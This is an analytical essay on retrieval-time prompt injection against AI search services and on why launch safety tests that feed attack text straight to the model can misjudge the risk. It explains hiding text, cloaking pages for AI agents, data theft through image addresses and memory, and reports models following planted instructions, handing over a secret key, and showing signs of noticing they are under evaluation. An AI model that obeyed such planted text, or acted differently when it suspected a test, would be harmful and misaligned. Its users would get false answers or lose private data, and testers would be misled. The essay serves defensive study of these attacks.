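# Safety testing of AI search products at launch and the retrieval-time attacks it can miss

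## How an AI search service works and where outside text enters it

An AI search service searches the web and has a language model write the answer from what it finds. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, count Perplexity, released in December 2022, among the earliest. OpenAI released ChatGPT Search in October 2024, and Google now shows model-written answers in its search engine as AI Overviews and AI Mode.

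On an ordinary results page, the user chooses which links to open and which sources to believe. In an AI search service, the model does most of that work, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing the answer. A retrieval-time attack is carried by content the service fetches while answering, not by the user's own words. Outsiders have found serious vulnerabilities to such attacks in several products within days or weeks of release. Following a single question through the service helps explain how a developer's tests could miss these vulnerabilities.

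### From the question to a list of pages

Before looking anything up, Google's AI search uses a model to turn a question into several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In the example from Google's guide for website owners, the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" produces searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT also typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, then reviews the first results and may send more specific queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. The first search is general, and a later one looks for conference news about a single compound.

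The first round of search queries depends on the user, the model and what the service knows about the user. ChatGPT, for example, can add the user's rough location to a query, and a search for restaurants can include a saved memory that the user is vegan. Outsiders can't influence this round unless an earlier attack left something in the memory. Later rounds are more exposed because the model writes those queries after reading pages that outsiders wrote. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) found in *Not what you've signed up for* that Microsoft's Bing Chat, after reading planted text, could run further searches for evidence supporting that text.

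For each query, the retriever then picks candidate pages from an index, a stored collection of pages that a crawler (a program that visits websites automatically) gathered earlier. Getting into the index is easy, and search companies want it to be. Google's *AI features and your website* mainly requires that a page be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet. OpenAI asks site owners to let its crawler in but doesn't guarantee placement.

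The developer of the service may not run the index. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that searches from those business and university plans may go to Microsoft's Bing. A developer in that position cannot inspect the system that picks what the model reads, however closely it examines the model itself.

The reranker reorders the candidates and selects which ones to pass on. Google uses its core ranking systems for this, while OpenAI says only that it uses multiple factors. The search company controls the formula, but outsiders control much of what it measures, including the wording of their pages, how often they update them and who links to them. Search engine optimisation, the trade of shaping pages so that they rank higher, is mostly legitimate. Ranking is an obstacle for attackers because a planted page that is dropped at this stage has no effect, however cleverly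 it is written. Luo and colleagues give this as a reason why prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) is less effective against systems with a retrieval step.

### From a web page to the model's context

Suppose a weedkiller seller's page ranks high enough for the service to use. The service then gets the page's contents from a stored copy or by making a fresh request to the seller's server. The stored copy may be out of date, since Google warns that its crawler can take anywhere from several days to several months to revisit a page. With a fresh request, the server sees some details about the requester and can tailor its response. This allows cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to a crawler or AI agent and another to everyone else.

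Software then converts the page into a form the model can process. A web page's code includes menus, comments and image descriptions that a browser may not display. The developer controls the converter, but the page's author controls what goes into it, so any text that the browser hides and the converter keeps will reach the model without a human visitor seeing it. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual places to hide text: code comments, white letters on a white background, image descriptions, elements positioned off the screen, and zero-width characters.

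Some products operate a browser instead and take in pages by other routes. Google's guide mentions screenshots, the page's underlying tree of elements, and the accessibility tree, a description of the page that screen readers also use. A filter on one route does not protect the others. Rijo reports that the security team at Brave, a browser maker, passed instructions to an agent through a screenshot, although the agent never parsed the page's text. He also describes a test from StakeBench, a 2026 benchmark for shopping agents, in which researchers changed only a product's image, not its text or ratings. The agent's selection rate for that product rose from 10% to 76.67%.

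In the last step before writing, the service assembles the context, which is all the text the generator receives for one answer. The generator is the language model that reads the chosen pages and writes the answer. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools the model may use, and the text of the fetched pages. The developer decides how these parts are ordered and labeled, but strangers wrote the text of the fetched pages.

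Luo and colleagues put this in a short formula. Call the model M, the user's query Q and the material that the search engine returns for it S(Q). The normal answer R is then

M(Q ‖ S(Q)) = R

where ‖ means that the service joins the two texts end to end. The attacker publishes something that changes S(Q) into S′(Q), and the answer becomes

M(Q ‖ S′(Q)) = R′

M and Q are unchanged. The formula probably slightly understates how much an attacker can influence, because it omits later rounds of searching, where one altered result can change the queries.

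### The answer and what comes with it

Luo and colleagues divide what the user receives into up to three parts: the answer, the references cited after individual paragraphs, and a list of sources, meaning all the pages the service accessed. Users usually have to click to see the sources. When Luo and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot, it showed only the pages it cited, so users could not see whether the model had read other pages.

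Answers can also contain links and images that expose users to attack. A link can display harmless text but lead to a hostile address. The risk from images is less obvious. An app fetches an image automatically in order to display it, so if an attack gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private text, the fetch sends that text to the attacker. Rijo describes this as a common way to extract data because it requires no break-in.

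An attack saved to memory can outlast the conversation. Greshake and colleagues built a test application with a simple store for notes and had an attack save part of itself there. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, which restarted the attack. Some services can also act for the user. ChatGPT, for example, can look up restaurant tables and, with the user's permission, fill in a name and email address on the booking form.

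The developer decides which of these features exist and what permissions they need. An outsider can reach them only through the generator, but a generator under outside influence can use all of them. Public documentation covers some of these stages better than others, and outside researchers have had to work out parts of ChatGPT Search's architecture by probing it.

### Why the model cannot keep data and instructions apart

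Other systems have had the same problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so anyone who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A redesign, standard by the 1980s, fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a related flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries solved it by passing the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

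A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and a stranger's web page go into the same sequence, and both affect the prediction in the same way. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this the centre of his argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has.

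He hedges this argument, which is based on how current models work; nobody has proved that a different design would fail too. One partial remedy is to mark outside text as data before the model reads it, which Microsoft found makes injection harder. Another, which OpenAI researchers proposed in April 2024, is to train models to rank a developer's rules above a user's request, and both above third-party text. Rijo objects that a ranking is only a preference. A defence therefore lowers the share of attacks that work, but testers can conclude from a run of failed attacks only that those attacks rarely work, not that the vulnerability is gone.

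### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the person typing is the attacker. The public history starts in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage containing an instruction to ignore the translation task. GPT-3 followed the instruction. Willison (2022) wrote about the example a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and his term "prompt injection" stuck. OpenAI had known about the problem since a private report in May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu, while Rijo credits it to the company Preamble and dates it to 3 May.

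In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in outside content, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The user in this case is the recruiter, who has done nothing unusual.

Greshake and colleagues gave the first academic account of attacks through retrieved text in February 2023. They built mock applications on OpenAI models, with search, email and memory functions that returned prepared content, and they also attacked Bing Chat. Instructions that Bing Chat's filters blocked when a user typed them got through when they were in a web page, and in most cases the model kept following them for the rest of the session.

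To avoid putting live attacks on the public web, the researchers placed the hidden text in local files and opened these in Microsoft's Edge browser, whose sidebar let Bing Chat read the current page. The text therefore never had to enter an index or rank in search results. The study demonstrated that the generator would follow a stranger's instructions once it had them, but reported no success rates. The paper suggested search engine optimisation as a way to deliver the instructions but did not measure how often that would succeed.

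### Five kinds of retrieval-time attack

Planted instructions are the best-known kind, and there are at least four others. The examples all use the question about the weedy lawn.

| Kind | One-line example |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A gardening page contains invisible text directing the model to recommend one brand of weedkiller. |
| Persuasive false content without instructions | A made-up trial report claims that a toxic product is safe around pets. |
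| Malicious links or code | A page offers a "dosage calculator" that installs malware. |
| Manipulated ranking | A seller buys links until its page outranks independent advice. |
| Cloaked pages | A server sends false safety claims to AI agents and an honest page to human visitors. |

A single page can combine several of these. Ranking tricks and cloaking are ways to get content to the generator, while the other rows describe the content itself.

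False content is hard for defenders to detect because nothing marks it except that it is false. It can also appear in search results without an attacker. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, sampled searches of the sort users make and found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. They also asked a search agent 1,000 health questions, first with search off and then with it on. Although nobody had planted anything in the results, the agent's yes-or-no position changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so I would not apply the figure to a large commercial service.

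In November 2024, a developer used code from ChatGPT that sent him to a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Luo and colleagues report that he gave the interface his private key and lost about $2,500 within half an hour. Dong and colleagues trace the code to an unreliable page that the search had returned from GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Cloaking, which predates AI search, traditionally means showing a search engine's crawler a respectable page and human visitors something else. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a version in which humans and security crawlers get the clean page and only AI agents get the hostile one. Agents are fairly easy to recognise because the software that drives them leaves traces in the browser and some companies publish their agents' identifying details. In Zychlinski's experiment, a web server showed agents a page of programming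 documentation that required a secret key from the user's machine to continue. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all supplied it. The experiment used one internal site and one coding tool, Cursor, with access to the user's machine, so it shows that the attack can work but gives little indication of how often it would work against a search product. Even so, a tester who opens a suspect page in an ordinary browser may see only the clean version.

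Hidden text is also an old search trick. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes white-on-white text as a search trick from 25 years ago that has now turned up in a US court filing. Google (2007) was already telling site owners to avoid hidden text and cloaking. Its current spam policies list white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen, and text with a font size of zero as examples of hidden text.

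The methods of hiding text have hardly changed, but the effect of the text has. Hidden keywords aimed at a ranking formula could raise a page in the results, but the user still had to open that page and could see that it was rubbish. When the hidden text is aimed at a model, it can change the answer itself, including what it says about other people's pages, and the user may never open the page responsible. Stripping out all invisible text would also remove unfolding menus and notes for screen readers, which Google expressly allows.

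Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies also apply to AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google enforces these policies by ranking a site lower or removing it. This helps when the candidate pages come from Google's index and Google has noticed the offending page.

### Who the attacker is and what the user sees

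The threat model here is a set of assumptions about what each party can do. The user asks a harmless question and sees only the answer, and the attacker can only publish pages.

Requiring a harmless question excludes users who are trying to break the system. Dong and colleagues also use only harmless questions in their tests, and they allow at most one unreliable website per question to avoid exaggerating the danger. "Publishing pages" follows Luo and colleagues, whose attacker has little money but can buy a domain, build a site, post on social media, edit Wikipedia (where others will probably revert the change) and use search engine optimisation. This attacker can't tamper with the model, the developer's instructions, the index software or the user's account, but can use the service as an ordinary customer to ask the target question, read the answer and revise the page.

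A safety test can reasonably make the simplifying assumption that the user sees only the answer. Some people do open the citations, as OpenAI advises, but this check is weak where it would matter most. A cloaked page shows them a clean version, and a page with hidden instructions looks normal to them.

The threat model also assumes the open web. Many companies use the same technique, retrieval-augmented generation, on their own documents, such as product manuals or internal policies. Dong and colleagues note that a curated store changes slowly and its owner can inspect it, remove a bad document and test again, whereas the open web changes all the time and is ranked by formulas that the agent's developer doesn't control. An attacker must first get a document into a curated store, but can publish on the web for free and then has to get the page ranked highly enough to be retrieved. Success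 rates from experiments that simply place a poisoned document in a fixed collection therefore can't be assumed to apply to a live search service without further evidence.

The two are not always distinct. Strangers can add text to any store that takes in customer emails or support tickets, whatever its owner calls it. Rijo describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot catalogued in June 2025, which let an attacker extract company data with a single crafted email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

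## What developers test before release

Before a release, a developer usually checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, asks experts to attack it, runs automated prompt-injection tests and gives some outside organisations early access. It publishes many of the results in a system card, a report on the tests and safeguards of a model or product. Some results describe the model on its own, others the model with simulated tools, and only a few the finished product. A search service's model can therefore have excellent scores even if nobody has tested whether a hostile page can get past the service's retriever and reranker to reach the model.

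### Refusal tests

In a refusal test, the developer sends requests that the model should turn down, and a second model grades the replies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that can research a topic online, operate a remote browser and run code. On OpenAI's standard set of requests, the agent scored a perfect 1.000 in six of eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI concluded that this set was no longer useful and added a harder one modelled on real conversations. The agent's scores on the harder set ranged from 0.803 to 0.989.

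In these tests, as in tests of jailbreaks (prompts that a user writes to get round a model's refusals), the harmful intention is in the user's message. A retrieval-time attack starts from a harmless question, so even a perfect refusal score gives little information about such attacks. Refusal tests also tend to examine the bare model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes how the company tested an August 2026 update to the models behind ChatGPT without the product's other safeguards, to check that the model met its standard unaided.

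Search gives developers more kinds of harmful request to test for refusal. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a ChatGPT feature that reads many web pages and writes a report with citations. One outside tester used the feature to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also worried that it could assemble scattered facts about a private person, and tested this with 200 machine-written prompts and 55 handmade ones. Both risks come from users misusing a search that works properly, not from dishonest web pages.

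### Red-teaming and outside testers

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. OpenAI asked groups of outsiders to test deep research for problems with privacy, forbidden content and risky advice, and to try jailbreaks and prompt injections. They got round some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, misspellings and Morse code. In one campaign, with browsing switched on, they wrote conversations that drew out unsafe behaviour and ranked the answers of several models. They judged deep research safer than the older GPT-4o in 59.2% of comparisons. OpenAI then turned the conversations into an automated test. Developers often reuse red-team findings this way, but the resulting test repeats fixed attacks and doesn't adapt them as a human would.

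Several cybersecurity organisations red-teamed ChatGPT agent for prompt injection, as did OpenAI's own staff, concentrating on attacks that could extract data. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers. That is a fair reason, but the system card therefore omits how many attacks were tried, what share worked, and whether a test page ever had to rank in a search.

Google's published account of human red-teaming covers Gemini in Workspace, its email and office software, where specialised teams simulate attackers. Google also collects new attack methods through internal and external programmes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, brought in the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Frontier Design before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less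 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They tested the underlying model, which Mythos shares with Fable 5.2, a more widely available version with stricter safeguards.

Outside testers have no product to sell and may think of attacks that the developer missed. But if the developer gives them only the model, they can't test the search index.

A newer problem for both internal and external testers is that a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often generated statements that they might be under evaluation than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model might be more cautious with an obviously artificial web page than with an ordinary-looking one, which would make a simulated attack look less dangerous than a real one.

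### What OpenAI's injection scores measure

Of the products whose cards are discussed here, OpenAI's deep research is the closest to an AI search service. According to OpenAI, a planted instruction could make the model give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or leak private data. OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions. It also stopped the model from opening or constructing arbitrary web addresses, so that a model following a planted instruction could not leak a secret key inside an address.

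OpenAI then built a test of whether planted text could make the model do any of five things: answer with a word such as "hacked", answer "access granted", name a random location, advertise a website, or carry out an irrelevant translation. The published percentages imply that about 30 of 986 text attacks succeeded against a research version without the safety training, and 1 of 985 against the version OpenAI released. Successful attacks involving images fell from 18 of 161 to 1 of 181.

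The drop is good evidence that the training worked against this kind of attack. But all five goals concern what the model writes, so the test covers only one of the two harms OpenAI named. It does not measure data leaks or how well the rule about web addresses works. All five goals also depend on instructions, so the test does not cover a page that lies about a weedkiller without giving the model instructions. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set.

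The table compares this test with those in later OpenAI system cards, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports some results as the share of attacks resisted. The table converts these to the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's aim.

| Card and test | Attacks | Number of cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research, February 2025 | Test set with five goals | 1,166 | 0.2% |
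| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, text browser, July 2025 | Synthetic web-page examples | Not stated | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, visual browser, July 2025 | Scenarios based on red-teaming | Not stated | 5%, 22% and 33%, by goal |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Known attacks placed in tool output | Not stated | 0.0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Automated attacker | Not stated | 0.21%, averaged over queries |
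| OpenAI with Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Curated attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | 1,810 | 8.5%, at least one success |

ChatGPT agent's results vary most. In the visual browser, it failed to disregard irrelevant instructions in 5% of cases. Attacks on data already in the conversation succeeded in 22% of cases, and attacks that required the agent to fetch the data first succeeded in 33%. The text browser's failure rate was 0.5%, but OpenAI generated those examples synthetically and drew the visual browser's examples from red-teaming. The system card therefore doesn't show whether the browser or the source of the attacks made the difference. OpenAI notes that all four figures measure only the model's behaviour and exclude the rest of its injection defences.

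OpenAI does not mention a live index or a ranking stage in any of its descriptions of these injection tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI placed the hostile instructions in the output of a tool, so the model received them every time. This is a frozen-context test, which gives the attack text directly to the model and skips retrieval. In an end-to-end test, the attack page must pass every stage of the service, as a real one must. OpenAI wrote in the same card that it had also included stronger attacks designed for search and for calling software functions, but the table of scores has only one row, for connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside apps such as Google Drive.

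A month later, in the Astra card, OpenAI retired the connector test and the "Search and Function-Calling" test because recent models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separated one model from another. In their place it relied on an automated attacker and on Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools. Gray Swan's attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and aimed at data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. These aims did not include the characteristic harm of a search service, which is a wrong answer that the user believes.

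In another test in the Astra card, OpenAI gave the model a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. OpenAI designed the test so that the model would nearly always find the board, and it did in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. Making the encounter nearly certain is an efficient way to measure how a model treats hostile text, but the test doesn't measure how often a search would turn up such text.

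### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also reports its injection results by the kind of agent involved. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test in the card. However, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The company tested the model as an agent in its coding tool and in computer use, without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

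Anthropic found that Opus 5's largest agent-safety gains were in resistance to prompt injection across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the model's card, which reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but it doesn't fully support the headline because 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a rare success.

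One Anthropic system card divides its chapter on prompt injection into external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, with separate parts for coding, computer use and browser use. The chapter has no heading for web search. The browser use part is the closest, since a browser agent also reads pages written by strangers, but how an agent handles a page it has opened is a different question from which pages a search engine offers it.

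Google published a white paper on Gemini 2.5 in May 2025, announced in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). Google's researchers attacked the model with several automated methods, retrained it on injection attacks, and then tested it again with adaptive attacks. The announcement's example is an assistant summarising the user's latest emails, which an attacker can reach without getting a page ranked in search results.

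### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A developer can run a fixed set of attacks on every new version to see whether an old weakness has come back. But the set stays the same while developers train their models against similar attacks, so after a few generations a near-perfect score may show only that the model has learned to handle that family of attacks. A search service may instead face an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds.

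OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026). It is a language model that trains against a group of defending models. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

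OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. A developer relying only on the human result would have thought GPT-5.1 was far safer than it was.

Other models also show a gap between fixed and adaptive results. The original version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.000 on the known attacks in OpenAI's August card, yet OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 1.000 on the known attacks, but it scored 96.23% against the automated attacker in the Astra card, or roughly one failure in every 27 queries. OpenAI had two versions of Sol in use that August, so the two scores may not be for the same version.

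Fixed test sets fall behind because they can't include attacks discovered after they were assembled. For example, an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct injection attack, which OpenAI named "Fake Chain-of-Thought" after the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. After further training, its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%.

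OpenAI also describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers reported in 2025, in which an email posed as routine office procedure. It worked in 50% of trials when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails. This rate is only loosely comparable to the 0.2% in the deep research card, because that test covered planted text in general and this one used a single carefully written email. Still, an attacker needs only one email that works, and an average over a thousand weaker attacks would not reveal it.

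Attackers can succeed through persistence as well as ingenuity. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed. Attacks must therefore have kept failing in some scenarios however often they were repeated, which a single average would hide.

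Adaptive tests also have weaknesses. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and then tested it with GPT-Red, so the 0.21% partly reflects training against similar attacks. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI guarded against this by having an attacker not used in training write half the prompts, but it describes no such precaution for the injection score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly says that the earlier GPT-Red results came from OpenAI's own test framework and need independent checks. The Gray Swan figure helps somewhat because its attacks came from elsewhere. However, they date from contests held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so their writers could hardly have adapted them to Astra.

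The automated attacker GPT-Red sees the target's response and can try again immediately. Someone attacking a search service may have to wait for a crawler to revisit the page after each change, and the new version may rank lower than the old one. So although a fixed test can understate the danger to a search service, an adaptive test on the model alone can overstate it.

OpenAI has used GPT-Red to attack a working product at least once, although not a search service. The target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red practised on a close simulation before attacking the real one. It achieved all three goals of the attack: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. The tester could see the actual consequences. To do the same for a search service, a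 tester would have to get a page into the index and wait for someone's question to bring it up.

### The developers' case for testing the model

Developers have good reasons to concentrate on the model. No ranking system will keep out every hostile page, so the model's resistance matters once one reaches its context. One model also serves many products, so training it to ignore instructions in web pages can benefit search, email and coding tools.

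Model tests are also easier to repeat. Search results change from day to day, so when a live service's score changes, the developer may not know whether the model or the web has changed. Testing on the same saved text lets the developer compare two versions and trace a failure to the model. The developer can also run thousands of attacks without putting anything harmful on the public web. OpenAI says human red-teaming takes too long to supply the number and variety of attacks needed for training.

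Developers can also add safeguards beyond the model itself. Anthropic published a test of Claude as a browser agent with and without such safeguards, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For the weaker Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.8% and then 1.9%, so it did better with the new safeguards than Opus 4.5 did with none. Testing only the model would therefore have overstated the risk of either product.

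Layers of defence can also limit the damage after an injection has succeeded, as with deep research's rule about web addresses and requests for the user's permission. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where OpenAI thought it should, and in at least 99.9% of cases involving payments, important messages or changes to who can see a document. Google describes its approach to Gemini as defence in depth, combining a hardened model with other security measures.

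This part of the case is weaker for search than for agents that act. A confirmation request can stop a payment, but a user who receives a false answer about a weedkiller isn't asked to confirm anything. A filter designed to catch planted instructions may also miss a made-up trial report. Protection varies even for agents that act. With safeguards on, the Opus 4.6 attack that VentureBeat describes still succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. The developers' argument justifies testing the model and the layers, but it doesn't remove the need to test how pages reach them.

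### Using one product's evaluation for another

Developers often build a product from parts they have already tested, and their cards reflect this. For Operator, an earlier browser-using agent, OpenAI drew on its safety work for GPT-4o, the underlying model. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, relied even more on earlier work. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that on prompt injection the post mostly referred readers to the ChatGPT agent card, then three months old.

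Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, soon wrote that the company had done extensive red-teaming for the Atlas launch and that prompt injection remained an "unsolved security problem". The older card linked from the launch post, however, gave scores for a different product.

Parts of an older evaluation remain useful for a new product. If the product uses the same model, it keeps that model's trained resistance to attacks, and developers can rerun the old attacks to check that nothing has got worse. The list of risks and the general design of the safeguards may also still apply.

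Scores carry over less well from one product to another. OpenAI ran the same data-theft tests on ChatGPT agent and Operator. The o3 version of Operator resisted 75% of the attacks that required it to fetch data first, while ChatGPT agent, which belongs to the same model family, resisted 67%. Reusing Operator's score in ChatGPT agent's system card would have overstated the new product's resistance to these attacks by eight percentage points.

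A new product can also change what an attack can reach. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory off to stop injections from extracting stored data, and said it might revisit the decision. Results from that set-up don't establish that a product with memory on is safe. Atlas can let its agent act inside accounts where the user is logged in, and OpenAI later wrote that its browser agent adds a threat beyond the usual risks of the web. If a search service relies on a browser agent's system card, the earlier tests cover even less of the product, because they didn't include the service's own retriever and reranker.

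Safeguards need checking again for the same reason. The ChatGPT agent card describes Watch Mode, which pauses the agent if the user leaves while it is working on a sensitive site, such as a bank's. Stuckey listed Watch Mode among the protections in Atlas. When Willison tried it there on GitHub and an online banking site, it didn't seem to activate on either, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application.

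## Laboratory tests of the whole pipeline against tests of the model alone

Several research groups have built small search pipelines in the laboratory to measure how often a hostile page reaches the model and what happens when it does. Their results suggest that testing the model alone can make an attack look more or less effective than it is.

### The chances that make up the risk

For one hostile page and one question, the chance of harm is

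P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(in context | retrieved) × P(steered | in context) × P(harm | steered)

where the vertical bar means "given that". "Steered" means that the page changed the answer in the way the attacker wanted, and "harm" means that somebody then suffered for it.

Suppose a page falsely claims that a toxic weedkiller is safe around pets. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Event | Invented chance |
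|---|---|
| The retriever picks the page | 40% |
| The reranker passes it to the generator | 50% |
| The generator repeats the false claim | 60% |
| The user acts on the answer and a pet comes to harm | 5% |

The chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.006, or 0.6%. A frozen-context test would measure only the third row and give an attack success rate of 60%. An end-to-end test would give 12%, the product of the first three rows. Both figures would be correct for what they measure, but a reader who took the 60% as the risk to users would overestimate it by a factor of 100.

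A developer can't correct for this by reducing every frozen-context score by the same proportion, because the text of the page affects several of the chances at once. Suppose the attacker adds a blunt instruction to the page. The generator now follows it 90% of the time, but the extra text makes the page a worse match for the question, so the retriever picks the page only 10% of the time. The frozen-context score rises from 60% to 90%, while the end-to-end rate falls from 12% to 4.5%. If the attacker instead rewrote the original page so that the reranker passed it on 90% of the time, the end-to-end rate would rise from 12% to 21.6%, and the frozen-context score would stay at 60%.

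The multiplication is exact, since each event requires the one before it. Errors arise when a tester multiplies chances measured on different pages. The formula also covers only one search. If a service turned the question into three searches, each with an independent 40% chance of finding the page, the chance that at least one would find it would be 78%. Real searches on the same topic overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower.

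Laboratory studies rarely measure the last chance, whether harm follows, since that would require real users. Most stop at the generator's answer.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven published attacks with and without the retrieval and reranking stages. They built a shopping assistant on a public collection of Amazon product listings. For each query, a retriever ranks the listings, and a reranker reorders the top ten and passes five to a generator, which recommends three products. Each attack changes the text of one listing and succeeds if the generator recommends that product.

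The researchers tested two retrievers separately. BM25 scores a listing by the words it shares with the query. The dense retriever converts texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. With both retrievers, the same small open model, Qwen3-8B, reranked the listings and wrote the recommendations. For each retriever, the researchers sampled 200 queries and attacked the products that the reranker had placed sixth and tenth before any attack, which gave 800 targets for each attack. Without an attack, none of these products would have reached the generator, because the reranker passed on only the top five.

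The attacks belong to three families:

- The instruction-override attack adds a fixed block of text telling the model to treat the listing as the most relevant.
- In the model-written attacks (CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP), another language model writes promotional text or instructions and revises them after seeing the target's output.
- The gradient-based attacks (SRP, RAF and STS) use the target model's internal weights to search for a string of tokens that promotes the product. Few real attackers would have this access to a commercial model.

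The table gives the results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. In the "generator alone" column, the generator received all ten listings directly. For the middle column, which the researchers call "frozen context", they kept the original retrieved list, put the altered listing in its old position and ran the reranker. This is a more realistic test than giving the text straight to the model. For the full pipeline, they put the altered listing back into the collection, indexed it again and ran every stage.

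| Attack | Still in the retriever's top ten | Success, generator alone | Success, old list with reranker | Success, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 59.3% | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review | 92.3% | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 94.8% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| SRP | 76.8% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
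| STS | 71.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

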